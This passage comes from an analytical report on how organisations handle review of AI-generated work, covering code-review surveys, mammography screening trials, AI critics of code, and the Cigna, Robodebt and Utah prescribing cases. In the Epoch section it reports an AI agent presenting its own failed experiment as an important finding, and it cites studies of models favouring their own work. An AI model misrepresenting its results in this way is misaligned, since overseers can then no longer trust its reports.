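| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging | 82% |
| Reviewers understand a change's intent but not every detail | 58% |
| Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny | 68% |
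| The organisation has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code | 14% |

The 47% who rely on agents to review their own code have not necessarily adopted automated review. A person may still read the change afterwards, and the 82% figure suggests this is usual. An agent that reviews its own work may repeat its own mistakes, so those organisations still depend on that person.

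According to these answers, most code is still reviewed, but it is doubtful how thoroughly. Gill says that people skim because nobody can read everything line by line and still do the rest of their job. The answers also suggest that many organisations are not ready for risk-based review, which requires someone to know which changes deserve attention. Only 22% of respondents said that their organisation counts the defects that reach production, so most could not easily tell whether reducing review had done damage.

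In an earlier LeadDev survey, 57% of organisations required a person to review all AI-generated code. Among respondents at those organisations, 38% were spending more time on review than before, according to LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026). Full review was therefore still a common requirement in 2026. The 57% and the later 82% don't show a rise in coverage, because the earlier question was about a requirement to review everything and the later one was about reviewing "most or all".

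Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. The question covered only the developer's own check, so a colleague might still have reviewed the code later. Even so, a company that relies on the developer as the only human reader can't assume that the developer has read all the code.

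People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Sonar says in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* that it recruited partly from its own user forum, and people who already use a code-checking product may worry more than others about faulty code. Engineers struggling with a review queue may also be more willing to answer questions about review. If they were twice as likely as other engineers to respond to LeadDev, their true share of 29% would appear as 45%.

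A larger sample would not remove this bias. The margin of error for 377 people is about five percentage points, but that figure applies only to a random sample. Several respondents may also work for the same employer, so the results can't be read as percentages of companies. The surveys are better evidence of which practices and worries are common among engineers who follow the subject than of how many companies have cut review.

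### Telemetry from Faros

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, argues that surveys miss damage that appears only later in its customers' records. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review, median review time was five times as long, and bugs per developer were 54% higher.

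Faros's 31.3% figure is an increase, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed. If it refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests per developer, some of the increase comes from developers merging 16.2% more pull requests overall. A team that had left 10% unreviewed would then leave about 11.3% unreviewed (10 × 1.313 ÷ 1.162). If Faros meant that the unreviewed share rose by 31.3%, the same team would go from 10% to about 13%. In either case, review coverage would fall by much less than the 21 percentage points that He and colleagues found.

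Faros's method also makes it hard to say how much of the change AI caused. A team's highest AI use usually comes late in the period, so layoffs, new projects or anything else that changed over two years could affect the comparison. Chen and Stratton, who had a comparison group, found a much smaller slowdown in approval and no significant change in bug reports. Faros also published only measures with a statistically significant correlation to AI use, which leaves out any that stayed the same.

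Faros has a commercial reason to report hidden problems that its software can reveal, and Meta's engineers have a reason to present their system as safe. Yet both describe reviewers falling behind and more code being merged without review. They disagree about the consequences, possibly because Meta chose which changes could skip review, while Faros counted every unreviewed merge, including unplanned ones.

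## Controlled tests of handing part of the review to AI

Meta reported that code stayed safe when some changes skipped human review, and Faros reported more bugs, but neither compared similar work with and without a reviewer. Breast screening researchers have come much closer to that comparison. In controlled trials, they reduced the number of people who read each image and counted the cancers that screening missed. These trials test what happens when AI takes over part of a check that people used to do, as it now does at many software companies. They don't directly test review of AI's work, because mammograms are not AI output.

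### Double reading

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend this double reading, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain it easily. The work is also repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

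Two readers still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only 70% to 72% of cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening, but their number is a good guide to how many cancers a reading method misses.

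### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran within Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

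A human still read every image. The trial removed the second reading only for images with lower scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For 100 women, that makes 90 + (10 × 2) = 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% cut.

The measured cut was almost the same. The workload and detection figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues:

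| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc credits it with a 12% cut in its headline. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and set the limit in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The trial is therefore strong evidence that most images can go without a second reader without a large rise in missed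 cancers, and weaker evidence that AI-supported reading misses fewer.

AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. They still raise sensitivity, which is the number of detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

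MASAI tested fewer second readings in combination with AI help for the remaining readers. That help may have made up for the cancers a second reader would have caught. A clinic that used the AI's scores only to save radiologists' time, without also giving them the AI's help, could get worse results.

### Images that no radiologist needs to read

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, gave AI more of the review than MASAI did. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the AI automatically labelled low-risk examinations as normal, while two radiologists with AI support read the others. Under this risk-based review, most images had no human reader.

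Radiologists read about a third of the examinations under this strategy. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy detected 15% more cancers than standard double reading and recalled nearly 15% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, but the increase in recalls exceeded the trial's limit. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed level, and the workload fell about as much as with digital mammography.

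Automatically clearing an image can miss a cancer but can't find one that radiologists would have missed, so the additional detections must have come from the third of examinations that people read with AI support.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that the trial evaluated the examinations of all 31,301 women under both strategies, so radiologists also read the images that the AI would have cleared. ScreenPoint makes the software and has an interest in the result, but the design is still good because it reveals cancers that the AI clears and radiologists catch. Cancers that both miss appear only in later diagnoses, such as those that MASAI counted.

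A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also applied several methods to the same examinations. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. One radiologist and the AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone detected 2% fewer, which was within the margin the study allowed. Under the AI-alone method, the AI would have cleared normal images by itself, but examinations it scored highly would have gone to a consensus meeting, where people would have decided whom to recall.

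*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with a Korean study in which a single radiologist worked with AI help. The combined detection rate was 13% higher with AI, but the reviewers advise against using that figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. In breast screening, AI can replace one of two readers, replace both or help a single reader.

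AI can also be used as an additional reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the mammogram, a panel of senior readers reviewed it. This use of AI adds work, so a programme short of radiologists has less reason to choose it.

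Programmes need to check the risk score wherever they introduce it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. With 39 months of follow-up, the system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted, so they had to reset the threshold. With the old threshold, a programme would have sent the wrong share of images to its radiologists.

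### People who review with an AI critic

In the screening trials, AI and radiologists examined the same images. Reviewers of AI-written work often start from an AI's comments, which can help or mislead them. In an influential early experiment on this, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

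Researchers testing CriticGPT needed code with known faults, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then looked for problems and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also raised more false alarms, including reports of bugs that did not exist.

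Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews covered the serious problems much better than those of contractors working alone, but no better than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors mainly improved on CriticGPT's reviews by removing false alarms. A company that measured only the number of bugs caught would therefore have seen no benefit from keeping a human reviewer.

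In a further test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person checked the answer while seeing the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they rated only 6% similarly poorly. Using AI to choose which answers to recheck thus turned up four times as many apparent problems per check, though the criticism may have caused some of the difference by influencing the person who read it.

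These experiments used short code, with no tasks spanning several files, and inserted bugs differ from the mistakes AI makes naturally. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the exact catch rates are out of date. Later experiments have looked more closely at whether people can tell good AI advice from bad.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a form of risk-based review in which an AI judged whether statements were factually correct and people judged those on which its confidence was low. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, among the best results of any form of help, but the display also made them rely on the AI too much when it was wrong. Showing people two contrasting AI arguments reduced this overreliance, but they did no better than unaided people even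 when the AI was right. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the arguments.

In a similar experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sent people 122 low-confidence items, of which the AI had got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of assistance raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers see this as over-reliance, because people who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

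AI comments can also make reviewers less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI criticism. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI may have anchored their judgement or simply given them the same information, and a trial using one paper cannot show which. Either way, a second reviewer adds less if both start from the same comments, which is why the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI did not see the AI's opinion first.

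Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not make them more careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The engineers spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly. A company that tracks review time could mistake this for deeper review.

### AI that judges its own work

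All these experiments kept a person in the review. A company that removes that person depends on the AI to recognise faulty work, including the AI's own. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the tests, reported in Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. If the same AI had checked its work, it would probably have made the same mistake again, because it had misunderstood the result.

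Owen and Bye (2026) describe another Epoch test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". AI agents tried to match a training method invented by human researchers, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

Using more capable models may not solve the problem of AI favouring its own work. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. These findings are a reason to have a different AI check the work, though Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors. This risk is smaller in breast screening, because no AI produced the image.

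Epoch has nevertheless partly automated one task, a simple chart-making step. Hong and colleagues removed it from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch compared the model's work with a human standard before automating the step, as a careful company would.

### What a company would need for an equally good test

Several features make the MASAI result trustworthy, and companies that cut review of code or documents usually lack them:

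| Feature | In MASAI | When a company cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Chance decided which women got AI-supported reading | The company picks safe items, as Meta did with RADAR, or reviewers skip what they have no time for |
| Follow-up | Cancer diagnoses over about two years | Reverts and bug reports, which miss faults that nobody notices |
| Known error rate | The trial measured what standard double reading missed | Few companies know how many faults their human reviewers miss |
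| Acceptable harm | At most 20% more interval cancers, fixed in advance | Usually no stated limit |

Random assignment would be the easiest to copy, since a company like Meta could still have people review a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval. Engineers who trace later failures should not know which half a change came from.

Size is a harder problem, because the precision of such a test depends on how many failures occur. If one group has a failures and the other has b, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between their rates runs roughly from the observed ratio divided by k to the observed ratio multiplied by k, where

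k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

MASAI's rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, which gives a k of 1.35. With the observed ratio of 0.88, this gives a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, the same as the published one.

To rule out a 20% rise in failures, a company needs about 230 failures in each group if the two groups turn out equally good. If one change in 100 is faulty, the test takes about 46,000 changes. The company that He and colleagues studied handled 196,212 pull requests in 28 months, so it could have run such a test. If one change in 10,000 causes a severe error, the same test for severe errors takes about 4.6 million changes, or more than 50 years at that company's average pace. Even ruling out a doubling of severe errors would take roughly 320,000 changes.

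Controlled tests can also take too long. Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A company that changes its AI model every few months would have replaced the tested model before results like these arrived.

Planting faults could speed this up. Like the contractors in OpenAI's experiment, engineers could insert bugs into test copies of changes and count how many the human and AI reviewers catch. A law firm could delete a necessary clause from a draft contract. Such tests measure the error rate within days and can include severe faults, but they cover only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

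Some errors never become visible, however long one waits. A lender that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. To find out, the lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the AI rejects and accept the losses. At the least, it would need a second person to assess a random sample of refusals without seeing the AI's recommendation.

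## Case records from medicine, insurance, government and research

Few organisations outside software development keep review records like the history of a pull request. Evidence about their human checks comes mostly from investigations, court filings and public announcements. These sources show four responses to having more work than people can check. Some organisations kept the check in name only or removed it. Others planned to move gradually from full review to sampling, supplied evidence that a computer could check, or limited how much work they accepted.

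### Cigna's bulk denials

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for a test it considers medically unnecessary, but in many states a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, must review the claim first. A nurse screened the claim before the medical director reviewed it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay for them without review.

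More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had asked Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings, and he and his team listed the illnesses for which the company would accept each test. Software compares claims with the list and sends mismatches to a medical director to deny. Former employees said that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the directors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

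At that speed, all 300,000 took doctors about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the two months. Muney said that reviewing every denial manually would require hiring many more doctors and would be inefficient.

The savings depended on the check costing almost nothing. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that PxDx would turn down 17,800 claims for it a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Until then, Cigna had paid every claim for the test without review. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the estimated savings.

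The change also shifted the cost of mistakes toward patients. Cigna had borne the cost of unnecessary tests when it paid without review, but under PxDx a patient could end up paying for a necessary one. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 1,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would hear about 50 of the mistakes and keep the money from the other 950. One patient who did appeal, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

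Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing in which each side's lawyers summarised their case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial.

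The patient's medical records are not on that list, so in both accounts the doctor is confirming a mismatch that the software has already found. The dispute is largely over whether this counts as medical review. A doctor signed every denial, so review coverage was 100% on paper, but a doctor who sees only the codes can add little to the software's comparison.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their main claim, for unpaid benefits, but let two others proceed, which alleged that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law. The judge also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their insurance claims, Courthouse News reported.

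By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent everyone whose claims PxDx had denied. The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate, and the trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027.

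### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an organisation without competitors can also remove a human check. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, and it began as a budget measure in 2015. Previously, officials who found a mismatch between a person's tax records and reported income investigated it before deciding that the person owed money.

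Robodebt relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight. A person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns them $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. They then appear to owe money for benefits they were entitled to.

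In early 2015, the Department of Social Services warned that Robodebt would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet was misleading. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2023 the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a phrase Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

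A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A reviewer would have needed more than the averaged income figure, because only payslips or similar records could show when someone had earned the money. With those records, reviewers could have found the problem by checking a sample of debts. If 30% of debts were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt. But the government already had warnings and complaints, and a sample would have helped only if somebody had acted on the results.

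Robodebt also suggests that competition is not the only reason organizations reduce checking. The department had no customers to lose, but the scheme was expected to save public money. Cigna has rivals, and insurance executives told PropPublica that similar systems exist throughout the industry. Muney had built one at UnitedHealthcare before he joined Cigna. But he described the motive as saving money, which would have appealed to an insurer without competitors too.

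Both systems used fixed rules, not modern AI. Cigna (2025), in its answer to the complaint, denied that PxDx was even an "algorithm". The Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as business rules that could not depart from set actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The cases are therefore evidence of what organisations do when software lowers the cost of making decisions, not of how often AI makes mistakes. A fixed rule's mistakes are easy to find in a small sample because they recur in every similar case. A small sample reveals less about a language model, which can handle one case correctly and fail on a similar one.

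### Planned sampling in Utah

Utah is testing a planned reduction in review, with conditions set in advance. In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatment to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the AI produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. The company says this is the first time a US state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. It described three stages of review, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

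| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

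In the second stage, physicians still review every case, but the patient may already be using the medicine by then. In the third stage, physicians review a little over 10% of cases. To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices as reasons for the state's interest. Nolla's price also depends on using little of a physician's time. A subscription starts at $4.99 a month, which would pay for about two minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour. A company could pay two physicians to approve each prescription during a trial, but would struggle to keep doing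 so at that price.

The safety targets can rule out common harms but not rare ones. If none of n patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Nolla would need about 30,000 patients without a serious event. This limit matters less for acne creams, which rarely cause severe harm. Nolla's AI passes cases that need other kinds of medicine to its clinicians.

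Agreement with physicians is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. If two dermatologists agree on only 90% of acne prescriptions, an AI could not be expected to match both of them 95% of the time. The first stage can provide the physicians' rate of agreement, because two physicians review each prescription independently.

The monthly sample may miss faults that are uncommon but not rare. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were unsuitable, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, but would have about a one in three chance of containing none. Reviewing every reported side effect helps catch faults that patients notice, but not cases where a medicine is merely ineffective and the patient stops taking it.

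The pilot followed a riskier one with Doctronic, which has been allowed since January 2026 to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be much stricter. It says physicians would later check a random sample of about 10%.

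In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was operating safely because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal.

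That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did not address the board's worry that the AI would later renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The state's stronger argument was that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each reduction in review, and that officials can change or cancel the pilot.

In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure most of them in later stages.

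Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The state has kept one financial incentive for safety. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This gives the company a reason to review more than the minimum if injured patients can trace the harm to a prescription.

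### Mathematical proofs and software flaws

Computers can fully check some mathematical proofs, unlike sampled prescriptions, which still need a physician's judgement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

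In the proof checker Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies every step, so readers no longer have to look for gaps in the argument. Someone must still confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the claim in the paper, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

Suppose a mathematician needs 20 hours to check an ordinary paper and two hours to compare a formal theorem with its written version. Checking all 722 papers by hand would take about 14,400 hours. If the code covers the main result in 45% of them, the total falls by about 40%, to about 8,600 hours, of which 7,900 would be spent on the papers without code. The checking would still take one person several years.

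The three withdrawals include only errors that somebody found within a day, so they are not an estimate of how many of the papers are wrong. Mistakes are also easier to miss in the papers without proof code. But a mathematician who doubts a preprint can wait before building on it, so publishing first and checking later usually does less harm in mathematics than in medicine.

People have to repair software flaws as well as check reports of them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws that a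 maintainer repaired without anyone updating the ledger.

Naito offers an explanation for this backlog that divides the time each item takes into three parts: triage (working out what kind of statement it is and how to assess it), judgement (assessing it) and response (acting on the result). More accurate AI can reduce the work of judging, but every additional valid report still needs a response. If a report demonstrates that a flaw is real, the maintainer does not have to establish this, but must still find a repair that does not break anything else. AI can draft the repair too, but this gives the maintainer another output to review.

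The backlog is also an exception to the forecast that organisations will cut review before they let work wait, since thousands of reports are apparently waiting. But the delay is risky, because an attacker may find the same flaw before the maintainer repairs it.

### Limits on intake

In 2025, before the preprint server arXiv set its monthly limit on submissions, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. The section cited a surge of submissions, as Naito recounts, and attributed it largely to writing with language models.

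Elsewhere, heavy workloads have been accompanied by weaker review. The machine learning conference ICLR relies on researchers to assess submissions, but AI wrote an estimated 21% of the reviews for its 2026 meeting in full. Some reviewers apparently replaced human review with automated review without any decision by the organisers. About one in twenty papers that passed review at two other computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

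Patent offices offer some of the best evidence that reviewers with less time do worse work. When a promotion reduces an examiner's time per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This finding does not depend on AI, but AI could put many more examiners under the same pressure. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

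An institution may not notice that its reviews are getting worse, because it sees only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, finding 30 and missing 20. If submissions double at the same fault rate and the rushed reviewers catch only 30%, they still find 30 faults but miss 70.

Limiting intake avoids this problem by protecting the time available for each item, but under a simple limit the total can still grow if the number of submitters grows. A count of submissions also doesn't account for their length, and a patent application with three claims takes much less work than one with 50 claims and 80 cited references. When arXiv requires peer review before it accepts a paper, it passes the work of checking to journals and conferences that may be just as overloaded.

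Naito proposes limiting submissions by things that a clerk or a simple program can count, such as claims, pages and references, so that nobody has to judge the content before admitting a submission. People who exceeded the limit could still submit after a waiting period tied to their identity. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the workload exceeds capacity a median of three years later with the limit than with added reviewers and better tools alone. This advantage disappears in most simulations if people learn to get around the limit within about six years.

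The waiting period would also delay urgent or valuable work, an ethical drawback that Naito acknowledges. A waiting period is easier to justify for preprints than for courts, where a delay can deny someone a remedy. A health insurer could not reasonably respond to a surge in claims by telling patients to submit fewer.

### How these cases came to light

The four responses differ in who bears the cost and in how anyone learns of a mistake:

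| Response | Cases | Who bears most of the cost | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal or no checking | Cigna, Robodebt | Patients and welfare recipients | Appeals, complaints, leaks and inquiries |
| Planned sampling | Nolla, Doctronic | Patients, and companies that remain liable | Physicians' samples and reported side effects |
| Machine-checkable evidence | Mathematics manuscripts | Authors, who must write the formal proof | The computer rejects a faulty step immediately |
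| Limits on intake | arXiv | Authors who must wait or publish elsewhere | Rejected or delayed authors complain, but valuable work that nobody submits stays invisible |

These cases can't be used to estimate how common each response is, because they became public in different ways. Reporters learned about Cigna's review times from internal records and former employees. The details of Robodebt came out through a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. Utah announced its pilots itself, and arXiv had to tell authors about its limits.

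Public cases could give a badly distorted picture of how organisations check AI output. For example, 100 organisations might check in name only, with two exposed, while ten adopt planned sampling and all announce it. The public record would then contain two cases of nominal checking and ten of planned sampling, although nominal checking was ten times as common. The record could also overstate nominal checking, because journalists and courts have little reason to examine an insurer whose doctors read every claim.

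Several lawsuits against other insurers have also gone ahead, but lawsuits do not solve the problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* explains that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that patients can find it hard to prove otherwise. A patient normally sees only a letter signed by a doctor, which looks the same whether the doctor reviewed the claim carefully or signed off in one second.

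A regulator could estimate how common nominal checking is by choosing insurers at random and measuring how long their doctors spend on each denial and what share of a random sample of denials outside reviewers overturn. Data from appeals alone would not be enough if only 5% of patients appeal. Insurers may already have some of these data. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

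## Rules that require a human check of each item and rules that excuse it

State rules required a doctor to review Cigna's denials, so on paper every denial was reviewed, but Cigna paid for the doctors' time and decided how thorough the reviews were. A rule can require that every item be reviewed, that the review be thorough, or only that a named person be accountable for the result, and cost pressure affects each kind of rule differently.

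Auditors and banks faced the same pressure long before AI. Both stopped checking every item because there were too many, and the law later accepted the practice.

### Auditors and the sample

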